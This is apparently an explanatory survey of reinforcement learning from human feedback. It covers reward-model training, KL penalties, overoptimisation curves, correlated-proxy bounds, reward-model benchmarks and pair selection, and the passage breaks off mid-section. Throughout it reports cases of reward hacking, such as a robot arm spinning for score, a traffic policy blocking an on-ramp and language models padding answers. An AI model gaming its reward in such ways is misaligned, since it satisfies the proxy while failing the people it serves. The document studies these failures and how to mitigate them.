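# Correcting a policy when people disagree with its learned reward model

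## How does the loop between trajectories, scores and human preferences work?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system towards a goal that people can recognise but cannot easily write down as a formula. The system being trained, called the policy, generates behaviour by assigning probabilities to actions or words. One complete piece of that behaviour, such as a robot's path across a field or a chatbot's whole answer, is a trajectory. People choose the trajectory they prefer from each of many pairs. A second system, the reward model, learns from those choices to give any trajectory a numerical score, and the policy then learns to produce trajectories that score higher. The score is called a proxy reward because it stands in for what people want.

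The reward model stands in for human judgment because reinforcement learning takes far more trials than anyone could watch. For this reason, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) applied the older idea of learning from comparisons to deep neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. But the reward model can be wrong, and a person comparing two of the policy's new trajectories sometimes prefers the one with the lower score. The disagreement may be due to a fault in the reward model, a mistake by the person, or a close call between the two trajectories. Most methods for correcting a policy start from pairs like this.

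### One round of training

Summarising Reddit posts is a simple example with a language model. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) started with a model that had learned to imitate the summaries people wrote of their own posts. In one post, a young man asks for tips before his first ever date, a bicycle trip to the beach. The imitating model's summary left out both the bicycles and the fact that this was a first date. A policy trained with human feedback included both, and added that he was nervous.

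To get from the first policy to the second, the researchers collected several summaries of each post from the current policy, the initial policy and the original human writers. Paid labellers compared two at a time and picked the one that would more faithfully convey the post to someone who could not read it. The researchers trained the reward model on those choices. It was a copy of the imitating model with a new output that returns a single number. The policy then wrote new summaries, the reward model scored each finished summary, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) shifted the policy's probabilities in small steps towards high-scoring summaries. New summaries went back to the labellers, and the researchers retrained the reward model on all the labels so far.

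Labellers preferred the summaries of a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained by imitation. Some of that gain came from the trained policies writing longer summaries. Controlling for length lowered their preference rate by about five percentage points.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the same method to InstructGPT, a forerunner of the chatbot ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers at once, which is quicker than comparing pairs because a ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons. The process can repeat indefinitely, with new comparisons collected on the current best policy, but in practice most comparisons came from the imitation-trained policies that preceded reinforcement learning.

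A robot's trajectory is a sequence of positions and movements, but people compare trajectories in the same way. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) simulated an off-road robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. People watched two clips with the same start, goal and obstacles, chose one, and ticked reasons such as safe clearance or a shorter path. A small neural network trained on 350 such comparisons scored each moment of a drive from quantities like progress and distance to the nearest obstacle. A clip's score was the sum of these scores, with later moments counting for less. The policy then trained on a hand-written task reward plus a fifth of the learned reward. It reached the goal without collision in 77.5% of test drives, compared with 67.5% for a policy trained on the task reward alone.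 These figures measure success at the task and don't show how people would have judged the new paths.

Nayak and colleagues froze the reward model before they trained the policy, so people's opinions of the new paths couldn't change the scores. *CLIFT* (Chen, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) did the same with a real humanoid robot. It used 100 human comparisons to calibrate a reward model once, then used that model to score the robot's attempts at packing a box, inserting a bottle into a carrier and passing a plate between its hands. Two cycles of retraining brought success close to 100%, so a fixed reward model can apparently be good enough over a short course of training. But a fixed model can't take account of people's objections to the latest attempts, which the full loop is meant to use to update the model.

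Many experiments use a model or program instead of a human labeller. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to judge robot policies, traces pairwise comparison from human judges to learned models and simulated labellers, which are programs that compute their preferences from a known reward. Simulated labels are cheap, and researchers can add errors to them deliberately. The known reward then serves as the gold reward, the standard of truth that researchers use to check the proxy.

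### From scores to predicted choices

The reward model outputs numbers and people make choices. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects the two. For trajectories A and B it assumes

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The probability that people prefer A is 50% when the scores are equal and approaches 100% as A's lead grows. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. For a language model, the score also depends on the prompt x, so it is written r(x, y), where y is the response.

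Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices. The measure of misfit is the cross-entropy loss, which for one comparison is

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)),

with a natural logarithm. The loss is near zero when the reward model gave the person's actual choice a high probability, and it climbs as that probability falls. Training minimises the average over all comparisons. In the simplest version, where the score is a weighted sum of features of the response, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that this is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two sets of features.

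Under the formula, people almost never choose the lower-scoring trajectory when the gap in scores is large. This is doubtful, because the rate at which people misclick and misread depends less on the gap. Christiano and colleagues allowed for such errors by assuming that one answer in ten was random.

### A contradicted pair, worked through

Suppose the reward model gives summary A a score of 2.1 and summary B a score of 0.9. The difference is 1.2, and σ(1.2) is about 0.77, so the model predicts a 77% chance that a labeller prefers A.

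| The labeller prefers | Probability the model gave this choice | Loss | Pull on the score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (score 2.1) | 0.77 | 0.26 | 0.23, widening it |
| B (score 0.9) | 0.23 | 1.46 | 0.77, narrowing it |

The pull is the slope of the loss with respect to the score difference. It equals the probability that the model gave to the choice the labeller did not make, so here a label that contradicts the model pulls more than three times as hard as one that agrees with it. If the two scores could move freely, and each moved by a tenth of the pull, A would drop to about 2.02 and B would rise to about 0.98. The predicted probability that the labeller chooses A would fall from 77% to 74%. In a real reward model, the scores of all trajectories depend on the same parameters, so changing these two scores also changes the scores of similar summaries, for better or worse.

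A single label that contradicts the reward model is weak evidence that the model is wrong. A model that predicts a 77% chance that a labeller will prefer A to B also predicts that 23 labellers in 100 will choose B. If exactly that happens, the 77 agreements widen the gap between the scores in proportion to 77 × 0.23, the 23 contradictions narrow it in proportion to 23 × 0.77, and the two effects cancel. The scores change only when contradictions are more or less frequent than predicted. A reward model therefore needs correcting where people contradict it more often than it predicts, especially where the gap in scores is large.

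Only the difference between two scores affects the prediction, the losses and the pulls. Scores of 102.1 and 100.9 would still give 77%, so a score of 2.1 means nothing by itself. Doubling the difference from 1.2 to 2.4 raises the prediction to about 92%. The comparisons don't determine a zero point, so researchers set one by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. For the robot, a choice between two whole clips also doesn't determine how much each moment contributed. Nayak and colleagues dealt with this by favouring step scores that are small and change smoothly.

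The labels are also relative. The preferred answer is the better of those on offer, as Lambert stresses in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, and both answers may be wrong. A label alone also doesn't record the reason for the choice. In an example used by Liu and colleagues, someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One answer is "Jacob Zuma"; the other names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change and are worth checking. The person chose the second. From that label alone, a reward model could as easily learn to favour longer and more cautious answers as correct ones.

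### The KL penalty

The policy trains on more than the score. Stiennon and colleagues, like Ouyang and colleagues after them, subtracted a penalty for moving away from the starting policy:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ).

In this formula, π(y | x) is the probability that the policy being trained assigns to response y after prompt x, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability under a fixed reference policy, here the imitation-trained model that training started from. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose training has made summary A twenty times as likely as it was under the reference policy. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so with β at 0.2 the penalty is 0.6, which reduces A's score from 2.1 to 1.5.

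The average of the logarithm over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence between the two policies, which measures, in units called nats, how far the output probabilities have moved. The objective is to maximise the average score minus β times the KL divergence. According to Stiennon and colleagues, this penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on, where the scores are more trustworthy.

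The penalty discourages good and bad departures from the reference policy equally. In the experiments of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), changing the penalty's strength did not change the gold reward that a policy reached at a given KL divergence. The penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, although the paper cautions that this result could be sensitive to the training settings. The penalty also adds no information about what people prefer, so that information has to come from new comparisons.

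### Three things called disagreement

The literature uses "disagreement" for three situations. Corrections address one of them, the contradicted pair, in which a person's preference conflicts with the reward model's scores.

Reward models can also disagree with one another. Researchers train several on the same task, called an ensemble, and treat the spread of their predictions as a sign of uncertainty. They often use this spread to choose which pairs to show people, before anyone has judged those pairs. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) call the spread a rough measure in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*. It can miss the errors that matter most. For example, if every model has learned that longer summaries are better, they will all agree that a bad long summary is good.

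People also disagree among themselves. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. In the summarisation work, researchers agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons, and labellers agreed with researchers on 77%. This disagreement limits how accurately any reward model can predict people's choices. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted the choices of the labellers they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of a separate group of labellers with 69.6%. People therefore disagreed with the reward models in more than a quarter of comparisons, about as often as they disagreed with each other. The two kinds of disagreement may not involve the same pairs, so an overall accuracy figure cannot separate the reward model's errors from differences of taste.

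### Where a correction can enter

Developers who find a contradiction can act on it at several points. The standard approach is to add the new comparison to the data, retrain the reward model, and then train the policy on the revised scores. The policy's behavior doesn't change until that last step.

Developers can also leave the existing reward as it is and learn an addition to it. This suits cases where someone has written a reward by hand and most of it is sound. *Preference-Based Reward Repair*, the algorithm in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), treats the true reward as the proxy reward plus a correction term g, and uses people's preferences to fit g alone. (Reward hacking is behaviour that scores well on the proxy while failing at what the proxy was meant to measure.)

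A correction can train the policy directly, without using scores. Direct preference optimisation does this for language models by training the policy on preference pairs. *FlowPRO* (2026) describes a version for robots. When the robot makes a mistake, the operator rewinds it to just before the mistake and demonstrates the right movement. The failed and corrected segments then become a training pair.

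Finally, the error may be in the labels, since the person may have been wrong. Lambert describes data contracts of about six weeks with weekly deliveries, in which buyers expect to discard more of the early batches because of quality problems. A wrong label left in the data distorts the scores each time someone retrains the reward model on it.

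## Why do a reward model's scores drift away from human judgement?

A reward model can predict people's choices well when its training ends and still mislead the policy later, because the policy changes while the reward model's parameters stay fixed. As the policy learns to generate high-scoring trajectories, they look less and less like the ones people compared, and pairs where people contradict the reward model become more common. The reward model may have few labels for the trajectories the policy now generates, its labels may be noisy, or it may have learned features that merely accompany quality. Even random errors in the scores do damage once the policy starts to select for them.

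### Few labels where the policy ends up

People can only compare trajectories that already exist. Training then moves the policy towards trajectories that were rare or absent in the comparisons, where the reward model has to extrapolate.

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied a simulated robot arm that feeds a person with a spoon. In almost all the trajectories used for comparison, the spoon approached the mouth from in front of the face. A sensible reward would depend on the distance between spoon and mouth, but the reward model learned to use the signed difference between their positions. The two are interchangeable in front of the face, but once the spoon passes the mouth, the distance grows again while the signed difference keeps changing in the same direction. The policy trained on this reward moved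 the spoon towards the head and even behind it, and the reward model scored that above feeding the person.

The reward model had already learned from 52,326 comparisons, so more of the same kind would probably not have helped. It lacked information about spoons behind heads, which almost none of the trajectories contained.

### Features that merely accompany quality

Answer length is the standard example for language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton describe two ways it can mislead a reward model. Longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the reward model infers that extra length always helps, although past some point it doesn't. Or length may have no effect on quality, but informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model that treats length as a sign of information will also reward padding. The researchers had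 seen trained policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. A confident tone could mislead in the same way if the confident answers in the comparisons were mostly correct.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar weakness in direct preference optimisation and related methods. Smaller models relied more on length. Correcting for length in the training objective did not fix the overoptimisation and may have made it worse, perhaps because length was only one of several shortcuts.

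Tien and colleagues call this kind of mistake causal confusion, and they measured its effect in three simulated robot tasks. A simulated labeller compared trajectories using the true reward, and the reward model received all the information it needed to reconstruct that reward. The researchers then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward |
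|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The reinforcement learning itself had worked. In the reaching task, the policy trained on the learned reward averaged 45.0 on it, while the policy that actually reached the target averaged 3.4. The first policy got its high score by making the arm fold up and spin.

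The arm spun because the reward model gave joint speed a small positive weight. In the training data, states with a high reward also had somewhat higher joint speeds. The weight hardly mattered at ordinary speeds, but the arm could spin much faster than anything in the comparisons, and the reward for that speed outweighed the loss from missing the target.

Removing joint speeds and other irrelevant inputs improved performance on the reaching task almost in step with the number removed. This did not help with feeding, where the misleading input was the spoon's position, which the reward model needs. Without the food's location, another relevant input, the reward model produced a policy that brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time with the same limited view, so the missing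 information was needed to learn the reward but not to do the task.

Tien and colleagues chose these tasks because they exhibit the problem, so their results show how large the gap between test accuracy and success can be, but not how common such gaps are.

### Noise in the labels

Random label errors harmed policies in the robot experiments, even though such errors, unlike misleading features, should average out as labels accumulate. Tien and colleagues tried several kinds of error, including flipping one label in ten and making the simulated labeller's choices probabilistic. The reward models' accuracy on new comparisons stayed high, but the policies got much worse. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse policies than others that had less data and 98.5% accuracy.

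The researchers also measured how far each learned reward was from the true one. Rewards learned from noisy labels were closer to the true reward than those learned from perfect labels on the training trajectories, but further from it on the trajectories the policies later generated. This is likely because only a few comparisons distinguish a real cause of quality from a feature that accompanies it, so a few wrong labels can obscure the difference without harming the overall fit.

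Averaging also does nothing for an error that labellers make consistently, which the reward model will learn as though it were a preference.

### Selection of the reward model's own errors

Even if a reward model has none of these faults and its errors are purely random, as likely to be too high as too low, the trajectories that a policy ends up favouring will still have scores that are too high. The simplest example is best-of-n sampling, which requires no further training of the policy. A language model writes n candidate responses, and the system keeps the one with the highest score.

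Suppose a reward model scores 16 candidate responses, and each score is the sum of the response's true quality and an error. Quality and error are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 16 standard normal draws is 1.77 on average, so the highest score is about 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.5 on average. Because quality and error vary equally, each contributes half of that score on average. The top-scoring response therefore has an average true quality of about 1.25, and the reward model overrates it by about 1.25 on average, even though the errors average zero across all 16 responses.

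Selection has still helped. A response picked at random would have an average quality of 0, and a perfect judge's pick would average 1.77. But the selected response's score is twice its actual quality. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is usually the one who overestimated the item most.

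The general rule, when quality and error are normal and both average zero, is

expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

If the reward model's errors have three times the variance of true quality, the highest-scoring of 16 candidates scores about 3.5 but has a true quality of about 0.9.

This produces contradicted pairs. If people compare the winner from the first example with a response whose score and quality are both zero, the winner's score lead is 2.5, and the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that they will choose it 92% of the time. Its lead in quality is only 1.25, so they choose it 78% of the time and contradict the scores 22% of the time instead of the predicted 8%.

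Larger samples widen the gap between score and true quality. With 1,000 candidates, the top-scoring response averages a score of about 4.6 and a true quality of about 2.3, though quality still rises as the sample grows. Random normal errors can therefore explain inflated scores, but not why a policy gets worse with further optimisation. Gao and colleagues make the same argument about their own results, in which true quality eventually fell. They attribute the fall mainly to the reward model's failures on unfamiliar responses. Another possibility is that a few errors are enormous, so the highest scores go to responses with huge errors and ordinary quality. Khalaf and colleagues cite 2024 work by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, which found that training with human feedback can still produce reward hacking when errors have such heavy tails.

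### The overoptimisation curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues studied how far a policy can optimise a learned reward before the true quality falls. Collecting enough human judgements to measure this fully would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised against each proxy with best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked both the proxy and gold rewards.

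The proxy reward kept rising while the gold reward rose and then fell. Simple formulas fitted the gold reward as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the improvement in gold reward over the starting policy, α controls the initial gain, and β controls the later decline. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence depends only on the number of candidates, n, and equals log n − (n − 1)/n.

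The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). With the invented coefficients α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats, which takes about 147 candidates.

| Candidates | KL divergence (nats) | Gold reward under the invented coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 |

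Most of the gain comes from the first 16 candidates, and the curve is so flat near its peak that stopping somewhat early sacrifices little of it. The gain returns to zero at 16 nats, or about 24 million candidates.

The reinforcement learning curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1. The same coefficients would put the peak at d ≈ 20, or about 403 nats, while doubling β to 0.5 would lower it to 7.4 nats. The real coefficients differ between the two methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to improve the gold reward and to reduce it, so a safe limit for one method is a poor guide to a safe limit for the other. The formula for reinforcement learning also fails near the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

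The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it predicted the result when they ran the experiment with 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so gold reward declined more slowly. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

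The gold reward was itself a model that gave perfectly consistent labels, so the curves leave out errors that come from human labellers. They also describe optimisation against a single fixed reward model, with no new comparisons collected along the way.

According to the 2024 study of direct alignment algorithms, the reinforcement learning formula also fitted policies trained without a reward model, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of the gold reward.

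### How far a set of comparisons can take a policy

The 2022 experiments gave no clear rule for how the amount of preference data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the policy may spend, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K)).

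The limit set by M follows from a selection argument like the one with 16 candidates. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. In the paper's theoretical model, the quality of each response is an independent normal draw, so the comparisons provide no information about any other response. No method can do better than pick the best response it has data on, and the expected maximum of 2M normal draws grows only as the square root of log M.

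The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, by about 0.7 nats each time the data doubles. A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, and a larger one risks optimising the policy for the reward model's errors.

Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs. They trained proxies with between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on these labels, used each proxy to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gold reward it reached. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, so the results support slow, roughly logarithmic growth more strongly than they support the exact formula. The pattern also held when noise changed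 a third of the labels, although the fit was a little looser.

The experiments did not involve human preferences or policies trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers also found each peak by looking at the gold reward, which developers of a real system don't have. The theory assumes that someone chooses all the pairs in advance, so it doesn't cover a developer who collects comparisons on the policy's latest responses.

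### Reward hacking without training

Reward hacking can occur without any training of the policy, because best-of-n sampling happens at inference time, when a finished model is answering a prompt. Khalaf and colleagues examined when reward hacking sets in and how to avoid it. They derive conditions under which the expected true reward rises throughout, falls throughout, or changes direction exactly once as selection gets stronger. A rise followed by a fall is reward hacking. If the true reward falls from the start, it is best to ignore the scores. One would expect a single change of direction if scores become misleading only above a certain level. There could be more changes if the true reward went up and down repeatedly along the range of scores.

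One remedy is soft best-of-n sampling, which selects less greedily by picking each response with a probability proportional to e^(λ × score). When λ is zero, the choice is random, and as λ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. With two responses that score 2.5 and 1.5, a λ of 1 picks the higher one 73% of the time and a λ of 3 picks it 95% of the time. The best λ is the one at which higher scores no longer go with higher true quality among the selected responses.

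In one experiment, the researchers took 60,000 responses and made the proxy wrong about only the top-scoring 5%, where true quality fell as the score rose. With around 50 or more candidates, soft selection with the best λ raised expected true reward about 10% above that of ordinary best-of-n. In another experiment, small proxies learned from a larger gold model's preferences, and some were trained with a quarter of the labels wrong. Tuned selection reached the peak of the reward curve and avoided the decline after it. But tuning requires true quality scores for a sample of responses, from a stronger model or another trusted judge, so the method reduces how often a system needs that judge but can't replace it.

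### A correlation that breaks under optimisation

A proxy reward is useful because it tends to agree with what people want under familiar conditions. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy visits. The base policy might be typical human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. Under this definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did.

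In one traffic simulator, a few self-driving cars help to regulate the flow. The true goal is short journeys for everyone, and the proxy is average speed. Under normal driving, a higher average speed goes with shorter journeys. But a policy optimised for average speed learned to block a motorway on-ramp. Cars already on the motorway then moved freely, which raised the average, while those on the ramp stayed stuck there.

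Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of hacking excludes some cases that other researchers would include. In the invented best-of-n example, the gold reward at 1,000 candidates is past its peak but still well above the starting policy's. This is overoptimisation, and Khalaf and colleagues would call it hacking because the true reward is falling. Laidlaw and colleagues wouldn't call it hacking until the reward fell below zero, the starting policy's level. Their threshold is practical because it shows whether the developer would have been better off leaving the policy alone.

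The definition leads to a guarantee. Let c be the correlation under the base policy, and measure each gain over the base policy in standard deviations of the corresponding reward. Then

true gain ≥ (1/c) × (proxy gain − √((1 − c²) × χ²)).

The χ² divergence measures how far the new policy's visits to states and actions have moved from the base policy's. The formula comes from splitting the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder that is uncorrelated with it. The remainder averages zero under the base policy, but a new policy can favour states and actions where the remainder is high. χ² limits how much the new policy can gain by doing so.

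Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the policy has gained 1.5 standard deviations of proxy reward. If χ² is 4, the subtracted term is 1.2 and the true reward has risen by at least 0.375 standard deviations. If χ² is 9, the term is 1.8 and the true reward may still have risen, but this is no longer guaranteed. A developer can therefore subtract a penalty based on χ² from the proxy reward, using a smaller penalty when the correlation is stronger.

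This penalty differs from the usual KL penalty in RLHF in two ways. First, the χ² divergence increases much more sharply when a policy favours behaviour that was rare under the base policy. A policy restricted to a tenth of what the base policy did has a KL divergence of 2.3 and a χ² divergence of 9, while one restricted to a hundredth has divergences of 4.6 and 99. Second, the new penalty applies to the states a policy reaches as well as the actions it takes in them. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, slightly smaller insulin doses looked harmless at each step, but over time they took the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The second difference disappears when a chatbot gives a single response to a prompt, because that response is the whole trajectory.

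Laidlaw and colleagues tested several penalties. The table gives the true reward, where higher is better, with the best strength found for each penalty.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy with no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
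| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Policies trained on the proxy without a penalty did worse than the base policy every time. The χ² penalty made a large difference to glucose control but very little to the chatbot, where results under the two penalties differed by no more than the variation between runs. Staying close to the base policy also limits improvement. In the pandemic simulation, a policy trained on the true reward reached −2.65, far above any of the penalised policies.

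Penalties of this kind don't always work. Tien and colleagues added one to their robot tasks, using a second network to estimate how far the policy had moved from the training data. The policy learned to exploit the combined reward and performed even worse. A proxy reward can also correlate well with the true reward on average but be useless for the improvements a developer wants, if those require behavior that the base policy doesn't produce.

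### Does accuracy on a test set predict a good training signal?

Developers usually judge a reward model by how often it picks the better response in a fixed set of comparisons. The robot experiments showed that a reward model with 96.6% accuracy can produce a policy that succeeds one time in ten. An average over a fixed set gives little weight to rare behaviour. Suppose one response in 10,000 uses a trick that the reward model overrates by 5 points. This adds only 0.0005 points to the model's average error. But if a policy learns to use the trick in every response, all its scores will be 5 points too high.

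Fluri, Lang and colleagues state the general result in the title of their 2024 paper, *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions: Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee Low Regret*. Regret is how much less true reward a policy earns than the best available policy. Khalaf and colleagues group this work with accounts that attribute reward hacking to distribution shift, the same cause found in the robot experiments.

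Tests for language models have become harder, which helps to some extent. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model has to give its highest score to the one correct response out of four, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Other questions, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, have several correct answers. The reward model should score all of these above every wrong answer, without strongly favouring one correct answer over another. Models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the original RewardBench. The best model at the time averaged 84.1%, scoring 98.4% on spotting off-topic answers but only 66.3% on checking precise instructions, such as a ban on a particular letter.

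Malik and colleagues found that reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 correlated strongly with results from best-of-n sampling but predicted the results of reinforcement learning less reliably. When a high-scoring reward model came from a different model family than the policy, training could produce a much worse policy. An earlier study, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), had found that among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after training.

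*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason why a reward model can rank every answer correctly and still train a policy poorly. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart they are. For example, a reward model might give gibberish a score of −1 and rank all fluent answers correctly, with scores between 0.50 and 0.52. It would give a strong signal to a policy that often writes gibberish, but almost none to a policy that writes only fluent answers, because those answers all earn nearly the same score.

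How quickly training raises the true reward depends partly on the variance of the reward model's scores over the responses that the current policy is likely to write. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to this variance to the power of −1/3, so a variance a thousand times smaller makes the minimum time ten times longer. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly, provided the inaccurate one happens to separate the right responses. That proof uses a simplified policy with an independent parameter for each possible response. In experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, they found that training on a proxy with a higher variance sometimes produced a better policy than training on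 the true reward.

Accuracy still matters, because a reward model with widely spread but wrong scores will move the policy quickly in a bad direction, whereas low variance mostly wastes training time. Razin and colleagues also expect less accurate models to be more prone to reward hacking. But both accuracy and variance depend on the responses used to measure them, and during training the reward model scores only what the current policy writes. The responses in RewardBench 2 came from 20 other models and from human writers. To find out whether the scores still match people's judgement, a developer has to ask people about the policy's latest trajectories.

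## Which trajectories should people be asked to compare?

Developers can find out that a person disagrees with the reward model about a pair of trajectories only if they ask the person to compare that pair. Sixteen answers to one prompt form 120 pairs, and a thousand clips of a robot form almost half a million, so people can judge only a small share of them. Developers can choose these pairs at random or use active selection, which picks the pairs whose labels should improve the reward model most. Most rules for active selection pick pairs on which the reward model is uncertain. This can reduce the number of labels needed, but the errors that damage a policy most may be ones that the reward model makes confidently.

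### Selection by ensemble spread

Christiano and colleagues used an ensemble of reward models to choose pairs, and many later systems for robots do the same. The developers draw a large batch of candidate pairs from the policy's recent trajectories, and each model predicts the probability that a person would prefer the first trajectory in each pair. The developers then ask people to compare the pairs with the widest spread of predictions, and retrain every model on the new labels. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) used three reward models and clips of 50 time steps, and repeated the selection at regular intervals while the policy trained.

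The table shows three invented pairs and two measures of how useful a label would be.

| Predictions of the three members | Mean | Variance | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.107 | 0.35 |
| 0.95, 0.94, 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.00007 | 0.001 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The first pair has 1,600 times the variance of the second, so only the first goes to a person. A cruder version counts only which trajectory each member favours. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) explains that the variance is then p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of members that favour the first trajectory. That is 0.22 for a two-to-one split and zero when they all agree.

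Information gain, the alternative in the same paper, estimates how much a label would help decide between the members. It is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. Entropy measures unpredictability, from 0 bits when the outcome is certain to 1 bit when two outcomes are equally likely.

The pair with three predictions of 0.5 shows why an ensemble is better than a single reward model here. A single model's entropy is highest for this pair, but all the members rate the two trajectories equally, so a person's answer would be little better than chance. *AERO* (2026) drops such pairs by limiting the members' average entropy. That average is 1 bit for this pair and 0.65 bits for the pair with predictions of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, so a limit between the two values keeps only the second, more useful pair.

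Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark for such methods from two walking tasks and two tasks for a robot arm. They simulated six kinds of labeller. One always picked the trajectory with more true reward, and the others each departed from this in one way:

- choosing at random according to the Bradley–Terry model
- picking the wrong trajectory one time in ten
- giving more weight to the end of a clip
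- declaring a tie when the clips were close
- skipping pairs in which neither clip showed much of the desired behaviour

Two leading algorithms that select pairs by ensemble disagreement often did badly with the first two kinds of imperfect labeller. On a hard task with a four-legged robot, labellers who could declare ties or skip pairs were more useful than a perfect labeller who always had to choose. Both findings matter for active selection because a rule that selects pairs by uncertainty may also pick out those that people judge least reliably.

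According to Metcalf and colleagues, the B-Pref experiments showed that an ensemble improves the final policy. Their own largest gains came from also training the reward model to predict what happens after each action, which needs no labels. With 50 labels on one walking task, this raised the policy's return from 21% to 66% of what a policy trained on the true reward achieved. The original method needed 500 labels to reach 74%. All the methods in that comparison selected pairs by disagreement, so the improvement was in addition to any gain from active selection.

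### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

Ensemble members that predict 0.95, 0.94 and 0.96 may all be wrong, for instance if they all learned to reward length from the same comparisons. Their agreement is evidence of accuracy only if their errors are independent.

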